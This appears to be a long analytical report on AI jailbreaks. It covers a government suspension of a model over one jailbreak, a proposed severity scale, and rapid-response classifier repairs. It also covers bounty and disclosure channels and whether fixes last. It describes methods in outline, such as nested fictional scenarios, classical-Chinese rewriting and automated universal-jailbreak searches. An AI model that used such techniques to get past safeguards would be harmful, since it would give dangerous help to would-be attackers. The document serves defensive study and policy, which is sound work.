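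Anthropic's precautions make it hard to call the launch careless. The company said that the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. It said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently did not count the UK institute's jailbreak as one. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate any jailbreak that succeeded. These precautions don't prove, however, that three days of public use was enough to judge the launch.

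The government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about cybersecurity. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

#### Was the response proportionate?

An order aimed at foreign nationals was a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 just as easily. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already faced fewer safeguards. Suspending Mythos 5 took a defensive tool away from organisations that were using it to find and repair their own flaws.

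Anthropic argued that no company could release a new leading model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw one. FAR.AI's July tests, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, support this argument because two rival models were cheap to jailbreak, while Fable 5 withstood the attacks. But Fable 5 is unusually good at hacking, so a successful jailbreak could do more harm, which gave the government a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

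Independent critics mostly objected to how the government had acted. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the office that had stopped Fable 5 was also letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all. It says that any intervention should at least follow a predictable process.

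Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a legal process with clear rules and a technical basis. CNAS listed cutting off public access among the possible responses to a sufficiently serious jailbreak.

A short suspension would have been easier to defend, because officials had a report from a source they trusted about a model with exceptional abilities, and could not know straight away how far the technique would go. But Anthropic had already checked some of the flaws against other models by 12 June, and the government could have repeated that comparison fairly quickly. A suspension of nearly three weeks is difficult to justify on the basis of this finding alone. It is easier to understand if the government also wanted time to secure the promises it got about future releases.

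### The repair and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop reported 99.9%), and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other jailbreaks or variations of this one.

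The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase but promised to reduce it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The biology complaints may have had another cause, since the repair concerned cybersecurity.

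Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks. The request set off a classifier, and the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8.

That substitution makes the value of the repair rather uncertain. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration, so for the flaws in Amazon's report, the repair may only change which model finds and demonstrates them. The repair is much more valuable if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which would make the jailbreak more serious than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

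### A scale for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic said that the dispute had shown the need for a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
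- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since the first axis already covers expertise in hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

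The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is. Otherwise, the total sets a level that reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became much more dangerous when combined with another.

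Adding the scores is reasonable if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk. Suppose the risk R is the product of capability gain G, breadth B, ease E and discoverability D. Then

log R = log G + log B + log E + log D

and adding a point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount. If G is zero, the whole product is zero, which is why a zero on that axis needs a rule of its own. A zero on one of the other axes just means the lowest score. Anthropic doesn't give this formula, but it does call the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

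The formula also gives equal weight to a step on any axis, an assumption that would need testing. A public trick that helps beginners slightly could get a higher total than a secret technique that helps experts attack a power grid. Reviewers could correct this by raising the secret technique's score, but they couldn't lower the public trick's.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and rate as CJS-0, or "informational", even though it led to the first forced withdrawal of a commercial AI model. Someone who suspected that the technique also worked on harder flaws would score it higher, so the scale wouldn't have ended the dispute. But it would have made clear to both sides that they needed to test the technique on those flaws.

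#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify Log4Shell, the logging flaw of December 2021.

The model produces essentially the same output in all three versions of the example. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something new and valuable, so it scores much higher than in the third version, which is set today. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

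The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, whereas CJS rates what an attacker gains from the model. Log4Shell scored 10 on CVSS (Intel 471, *Log4Shell*, 2021) and is still just as dangerous to an unpatched server, but a chatbot that describes the flaw today adds almost nothing to that danger.

### Who decides what attackers can already do?

Log4Shell is an easy example because the date it became public is well known. Grading a new jailbreak is harder because the reviewer has to judge what every other model and tool can do, including tools that their owners keep secret. Even with Log4Shell, nobody could have proved in December 2021 that no intelligence agency already knew about the flaw. In practice, the reviewer has to estimate what tools the likely attackers have, and these would differ between a criminal group and a state.

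It is also unclear whether the baseline should include what other models do only after a jailbreak. If a rival's model can find the same flaw after a $200 jailbreak, an attacker can get the capability there, so including it gives a more realistic measure of the extra risk. But then the least protected of the capable models sets the baseline, and every company has less reason to fix its own safeguards.

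A company can also raise the baseline by releasing its own models. Anthropic's exploit comparison included five models that Anthropic had already put on sale, four of them earlier versions of Opus or Sonnet and the other Haiku. Once a developer has released a model with some ability, a later jailbreak that unlocks the same ability looks harmless by comparison.

Small gains can therefore add up without any jailbreak scoring high. Suppose each new model, when jailbroken, makes an attacker 10% faster than the best tool already available, and reviewers treat 10% as too little to count. After ten such models, the attacker is about 2.6 times as fast (1.1¹⁰), although every jailbreak scored zero. Reviewers could catch this by comparing each jailbreak with a fixed set of older tools, such as those available in 2024, as well as with today's.

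Anthropic's hacking cases from 2026 showed that gains in speed matter. The scale can account for speed, because its top score for capability gain covers help that greatly accelerates experts. In practice, it does so only if the reviewer compares how long a task takes with each tool, as well as whether each tool can complete it.

### Should a developer grade its own flaws?

A company that gives a low score to a jailbreak of its own model avoids bad publicity, expensive repairs and perhaps a government order. The rule against lowering the final level partly guards against this. But reviewers score capability gain first, and a zero ends the process, so a biased reviewer could give a zero there and have no need to lower the final level.

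People who report jailbreaks already complain about this conflict of interest. Gleave and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to researchers but dispute how serious their findings are and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so he has seen the process more closely than most outsiders.

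Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring systems and recommends giving the scale to an independent body. It prefers OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project, which also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies.

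CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and grade it. Its grading criteria partly overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
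| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Does it keep working over long agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

The "depth" axis is a useful addition because a technique that works for one answer may fail over the many steps of a real intrusion. Industry-wide testing is even more important because it would provide the comparison with other models that Anthropic had to make in its own defence. A government agency isn't neutral either, especially when the government has just suspended a product. The agency would be more credible if it published as much of its evidence as was safe and let the developer challenge the result.

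### What software scores can teach

Security teams have had CVSS for about two decades, and their experience suggests that even a good severity score shouldn't decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that considers, among other things, whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

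CJS avoids part of this problem by accounting for what attackers already have and how easily they can use a jailbreak. But it describes only the jailbreak, not the system around it. The same technique might make a shop's chatbot give an embarrassing answer, or make an agent delete the company servers it can access. Resilient Cyber argues that a complete assessment must include what the model can reach and what it can do without approval, but doubts that most organisations will do this extra work, since most never did it for CVSS.

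A severity score also doesn't measure whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Security teams have the Exploit Prediction Scoring System to help them judge this for software flaws. Anthropic's draft has nothing comparable, though the company says it would begin emergency measures at once if a jailbreak were already causing devastating harm to a power grid or banking system.

### Progress by late 2026

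In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such tests measure models rather than jailbreaks, but they could give reviewers a better baseline than a developer's hurried comparison during a crisis.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four axes, so the idea has spread from one company and its partners to the wider industry. A shared scale would make it easier for developers to compare jailbreaks. Outsiders would still need a way to check the scores, because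 the Forum's members make the models whose jailbreaks would be graded.

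## How are jailbreaks found, reported and fixed, and do the fixes last?

A developer that knows about a jailbreak can usually block it, sometimes within a day. The fix tends to stop the reported method and many close variants, but a skilled attacker may find another jailbreak within hours. Some reports never reach anyone who could act on them, because several large AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Few people have measured how long fixes last.

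### One jailbreak from discovery to repair

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one repair in unusual detail. Before releasing the model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Its researchers tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With all blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

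The jailbreak still succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards on. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and reran the same attack, which succeeded on none of the tasks.

That zero is for only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in the same system, even as OpenAI blocked the ones the institute reported. Unlike a criminal, the institute's experts could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

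A jailbreak reported from outside the company needs more checking. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a screenshot of a single success doesn't show that the method is reliable. The developer has to reproduce it and then decide whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

This second step often causes arguments. In June 2026 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5 discussing explosives, chemistry and hacking. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. In July Pliny said they were withholding a universal jailbreak. Withholding a working method keeps copycats from using it, but outsiders can't check the claim and the developer can't fix the flaw.

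Testers should attack a system again after a repair, but they don't always get a proper chance. The Decoder reported that the UK institute couldn't check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. The cooperation had gone more smoothly from May to August 2025, when the institute repeatedly attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The two teams met about once a week.

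Even extensive testing leaves gaps, especially in areas that get less attention. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and at least three groups said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media. They reported getting instructions for explosive devices. One group, NeuralTrust, used a method it had already named and got a recipe for a petrol bomb, though such recipes are not secret.

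### Why a developer can't patch a model like a program

A programmer can fix ordinary software by rewriting the faulty line of code, and can usually work out what else the change affects. A language model's refusals depend on billions of weights that also produce its answers on unrelated subjects, such as cooking and tax law, so its developer can only train it on more examples and then test what has changed.

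This training can go wrong if the model learns to recognise the wording of the examples and misses the same trick in different words, or if it starts refusing harmless requests that look similar. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher interviewed for *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, compares the method to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and no list can be complete. That is right, though a model can also generalise from a list.

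Developers often retrain a classifier instead of the main model, because it is smaller and they can change it separately. But a retrained classifier can also block too little or too much. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and admits that they interfere with some harmless work. It lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 likewise blocked more ordinary coding than before.

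Fixing some jailbreaks makes the model less useful, because they rely on an ability that customers want. Willison quotes an argument, made about the Fable 5 dispute, that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. On this view, Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

A new fix may also weaken an old one, because training a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at recognizing earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier designed to avoid this, and reports that after training on new attacks, this classifier retained more of what it had learned before than existing classifiers did.

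### Rapid response

Most earlier research looked for a defence that would resist every jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, block the whole class.

Peng and colleagues' method starts once the developer has noticed a successful attack. A second language model summarises how the attack works and writes many imitations aimed at other harmful requests, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. The developer then trains a classifier on the original attack, the imitations and many harmless requests.

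They tested this with six kinds of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened prompts. They gave the classifier one example of each kind of attack, and the second model made 1,000 attempts to imitate each kind. Afterwards, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often on average. Variants that the classifier had never been given, such as requests in a different code, succeeded 93.6% less often.

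When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. With the full number of imitations, this fell to about 1.3%. Simple pattern-matching rules also stopped most repeats after one example, but did much worse on variants.

The difference between a 99.6% and a 93.6% reduction in success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If the original jailbreak and its variants each worked half the time before the repair, the original would now work on 0.2% of attempts and the variants on 3.2%. Over 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 6% with the original and about 62% with the variants.

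Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the classifier was trained partly on harmless requests from the same collection as the test, so a developer might see more false alarms with its own customers.

A real attacker would probably do better than these tests suggest, because the researchers chose their variants in advance, while an attacker can study the repaired system and look for what it misses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that rapid response is a poor defence if a single answer can do great harm, because the developer learns of the attack only after it has succeeded. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, where the developer may repair the system before the attacker has finished.

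### Repairs in a working product

By 2026 at least one company was using a similar approach on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to protect other organisations' chatbots. For each new threat, Sangfor's staff used to collect examples, label data, retrain the classifier and release it by hand, which took between a few days and two weeks. They could handle three or four new threats a month.

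Now the staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, and AI agents do most of the rest. The agents write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and then favour the ones that correct the current classifier's mistakes. When one new jailbreak rewrote requests in classical Chinese, the agents also rewrote harmless requests in that style, because the classifier might otherwise have learned to block anyone who wrote that way.

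A repair now takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90, and includes about two hours of human work. Ming and colleagues report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. At the old rate, the staff would have dealt with six to eight.

Sangfor also looks for kinds of harm that nobody has reported yet. Its software gives each conversation x a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

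Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cos measures how closely two lists match. The sum runs over the ten training examples x′ most like the conversation. The software keeps conversations that score above a threshold, groups similar ones, and sends any group that reaches 30 conversations to a person. This should work for a problem that many customers share, but it would miss a careful attacker who has only a few conversations.

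These repair times are impressive, but they measure how quickly Sangfor fixes a weakness, and an attacker may find another the next day. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), published in November, still says existing defences struggle to adapt to unseen jailbreaks in time.

### Where can somebody report a jailbreak?

Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, reviewed the reporting channels in August 2026. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak.

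| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | The same |
| Anthropic | HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid, open to anyone, no NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No promise of action |
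| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A general safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks excluded |

Anthropic set up the HackerOne programme after the dispute over Fable 5. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can alert other developers whose models have the same weakness. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty for those jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing them without its consent, even after they are resolved.

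An email address for reporting jailbreaks is of little use if nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Researchers can also report jailbreaks to a third party. The bounty company 0DIN pays for jailbreaks of various models. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988 and has also handled some jailbreak reports.

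### Why companies keep jailbreaks secret

Some secrecy is reasonable because if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can copy it, including dangerous people. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI systems for help with weapons and planning attacks.

That doesn't justify permanent silence about jailbreaks that developers have fixed. Companies also have self-interested reasons for silence. A successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and a written record of known dangers could help somebody sue for negligence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. Their evidence is indirect and doesn't show why any particular report went unanswered. Legal scholars had warned about this incentive, and OpenAI testified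 in April 2026 for a bill that would limit developers' liability, though it later withdrew its support.

Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks for a different reason, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support their view on blocking known attacks. Google has a point about the underlying weakness, because a new classifier leaves it in the model, but that doesn't justify rejecting reports that could help in the meantime.

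#### What would a better system look like?

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want companies to make several changes now. NDAs should still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert, keep their programmes open all year and routinely share data on jailbreaks with one another.

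In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish figures on how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool depends on companies choosing to take part.

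Sharing reports between developers is probably the most useful of these ideas, since one jailbreak often works on several companies' models and current NDAs may stop the person who found it from telling the other companies. The clearinghouse would need strong security, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves. It also couldn't simply copy the rule for software flaws that researchers may publish full details once a fix is out, because a published prompt may still work on an open-weight model or give somebody the idea for a variant.

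### How long do fixes last?

The best public figures on whether old jailbreaks still work come from 0DIN, which tests its catalogue of known techniques on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was therefore vulnerable to 70% as many techniques as Opus 4.7. Fable 5's stricter safeguards seem to have stopped many old techniques at once, although Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

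These figures are only a rough guide to how long fixes last. Hall doesn't say how many of the techniques Anthropic had tried to fix, how large the catalogue was each time, or how harmful the answers were. 0DIN also sells a scanner that tests for such weaknesses. Still, a jailbreak can work on later models than the one it was made for, as FAR.AI also found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A jailbreak called Inception, which relies on nested fictional scenarios, may have lasted much longer. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre notified Anthropic in March 2025 and had received no statement when it published the notice in April. It rated the jailbreak low in severity on its own, and wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent it.

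In December 2026 a researcher complained that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic had marked his reports as "resolved", but the same prompts still worked when he tried them a few days before the company's stock market listing. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his emails and that even a basic blacklist would have stopped the attack.

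If he is right, a known jailbreak worked more than 20 months after Anthropic first heard of it. That would be a serious lapse in retesting, because checking an old prompt on a new model takes minutes. It is less clear that the fix weakened over time, since the original repair may never have worked, or a later model may have made the jailbreak possible again. The complaint is also one person's account, and the topics he tested include petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which developers guard less closely than biological weapons.

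Attackers have become more sophisticated as defences have improved, according to Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. A fix can therefore keep blocking the old method while protecting the system less and less. OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.6 stopped the original attack completely, but the institute's experts still found others, often within hours. Developers don't publish how long an ordinary criminal would need to find another attack after a repair, although that is the most useful thing to know about the repair.

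## Is it worth fixing flaws and training for safety when protection is incomplete?

Blocking one jailbreak may look like wasted effort if somebody can always find another. Software companies have faced the same criticism for decades because people keep finding security flaws in their programs. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives the example of a single repair, which is a clear improvement if a program has six flaws but makes no visible difference if it has 6,000.

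Fixing flaws in AI models and training them for safety is usually worthwhile even when protection is incomplete. A safeguard that an expert can break may still stop most of the people who would otherwise do harm. But much of the benefit disappears if those people can easily switch to a less protected model, and the remaining harm grows as models become more capable.

### Does fixing flaws use them up?

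Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), tested this objection on software. If repairs were using up the flaws in a version of a program, people should find new ones less often as that version ages. He looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no statistically clear decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered a program and found a clear decline only for those from 1999, one of the four years he tested.

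Rescorla also fitted a curve to all 1,391 flaws in his data, although he thought this would exaggerate any decline:

rate of discovery = A e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the age of a flaw in months, A is the initial rate, and the estimate of θ is 48.6 months. Half the flaws would then still be undiscovered after θ ln 2, or about 34 months. (Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.) By then, many users have moved to a newer version with flaws of its own. Rescorla recommended putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into installing fixes quickly and recovering from attacks.

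When Rescorla announced the paper on a security mailing list, Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, compared Rescorla's advice to giving up bailing a leaking ship because the water level isn't falling. That reply works for a program that gains new flaws as fast as people repair the old ones. But Rescorla studied specific versions of programs, which gain no new flaws, so the water level should have fallen.

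His data were a bigger problem. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), pointed out that the database's discovery dates could be off by months, and that it often didn't show when a flaw had entered the program. It also didn't show how hard people were looking. If twice as many people search each year, the rate of discovery can stay steady even as fewer flaws remain.

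Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), therefore collected better data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws through the source code to find when each had appeared, and 87 were present in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half, a statistically significant fall. They estimated that about two-thirds of all the flaws in that first version had been found by the end.

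So repairs did use up the flaws in OpenBSD, but slowly. Even the original flaws that people reported took a median of at least 2.6 years to come to light, and OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful. Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, couldn't measure how much effort people put into the search. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their main result. It extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both systems became more secure, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

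### Would somebody else have found the flaw?

Even if repairs barely reduce the stock of flaws, a repair is useful when a criminal would otherwise have found the same flaw. Rescorla set this benefit against a cost. Publishing a fix tells criminals about the flaw while many users still haven't installed the fix. On his model, reporting a flaw reduces harm only if

p (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

where p is the chance that a criminal would find the flaw independently, C₁ is the cost of attacks while it is still secret, and C₂ is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. This is the same as

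C₁ / C₂ > 1/p − 1

so the smaller the chance of rediscovery, the worse secret attacks have to be before reporting a flaw pays off.

Rescorla thought p was very small. Two 2017 studies gave conflicting estimates. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of software flaws unknown to the makers. According to CyberScoop, others had discovered about 0.87% of such a collection after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often different people reported the same flaw to the software's maker, using more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Their overall figure was 12.7%.

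| Source | What it measured | Rate | How many times C₂ must C₁ be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Secret flaws discovered by others within a year | 5.7% | 16.5 |
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws credited to more than one finder | just under 8% | about 12 |
| Herr and colleagues | All the flaws in their data | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Herr and colleagues | Android flaws | 21.9% | 3.6 |

The last column shows the result of Rescorla's formula for each rate, using his assumption that only criminals rediscover flaws. This assumption favours reporting flaws.

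The estimates differ partly because they describe different kinds of flaw. An expert group chose the RAND flaws for private use, so they were probably harder to find than the average reported bug. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that the RAND collection was small and possibly unusual. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first results after learning that Google's testing software had created many of the duplicate Chrome reports. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, as a criminal would.

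AI has since made both estimates look low for at least some software. The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the Linux kernel's security team used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. He says the team also sees duplicates every day, with different people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that such duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of them (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*).

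These duplicates come from people who want the flaws fixed, but criminals can run the same tools. If the chance of rediscovery rose to 90%, secret attacks would need to do only a ninth as much damage as later ones for reporting to be worthwhile.

Duplicates also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If two teams search independently, the total is about

(flaws found by team 1 × flaws found by team 2) / flaws found by both

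Suppose two teams each find 50 flaws. If 25 are the same, there are probably about 100 in all, and if only two are the same, about 1,250. Teams that use the same AI tools don't search independently and would find more of the same flaws, so this estimate would be too low. The estimate is also a poor guide to flaws that only a better tool could find.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is optimistic that developers can run out of flaws to fix. Its security team's *The zero-days are numbered* describes fixing 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified, and argues that a program people can understand contains a finite number of flaws. An earlier Claude model had led to only 22 fixes. The increase is good evidence that AI can speed up repair, but it also shows that the weaker model missed many flaws, and the next model may find more.

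### What carries over to AI models?

Jailbreaks are much less likely to run out than software flaws, because retraining a model rarely removes a weakness completely. OpenBSD's improvement also depended on old code staying in use. In the last version studied, 61% of the code had not changed since the first version. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may have weaknesses that the last one didn't.

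AI developers can make jailbreaks more expensive even if they can't prevent them all. Mozilla says browser makers never expected to eliminate exploits, and aimed to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. This is a sensible aim for AI developers too.

Rescorla's main objection to reporting flaws hardly applies to closed models, because the developer can update the safeguards for everyone without publishing the jailbreak. C₂ is then close to zero, so a fix reduces harm even if others are unlikely to rediscover the flaw. Rescorla recognised that his calculation would change if companies could fix flaws without disclosing them.

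The objection still applies to open-weight models, because a published jailbreak may keep working on old copies.

### How much harm does a higher cost prevent?

The expected harm from misuse of a model is roughly

H = N × s(c) × u × D

N is the number of people who would misuse the model if they could, and s(c) is the share who get through when a jailbreak costs c. The uplift u is how much the model's help adds to each person's chance of doing serious harm, and D is the damage when one of them succeeds.

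Suppose 1,000 people with different budgets want to misuse an AI system. When FAR.AI tested leading models in 2026, a universal jailbreak cost $58 for the weakest model. For the two strongest, it would have cost at least about $14,200, if one existed. The budgets below are invented.

| Most that each person would spend | People | Get through at $58 | Get through at $14,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
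| $500 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $1 million | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 30 |

Suppose the model's help raises each person's chance of doing $1 million of damage by one percentage point. At $58, the expected harm is 400 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $4 million. At $14,200, it is $300,000, or 92.5% less, even though the safeguard can still be broken.

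The result depends heavily on the assumption that most would-be misusers have little money, skill or patience. Nobody has counted them, so this assumption could be quite wrong. The hackers and propagandists whom AI companies have caught mostly used false pretexts, disguised locations and stolen keys, which suggests that even serious criminals prefer easy methods. But careless people are easier to catch, so those caught may be less capable than those who weren't.

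The two prices also come from different models, so they don't show what any one company gained by improving its safeguards. They cover the search for a jailbreak, which an attacker pays for only once. Somebody who spends $14,200 and then makes 100 attacks has paid $142 per attack. If that person posts the method online, the other 999 can use it for almost nothing. A high price therefore helps more the faster the developer notices and blocks a jailbreak, because the attacker then has to pay to find another.

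### What if people move to a weaker model?

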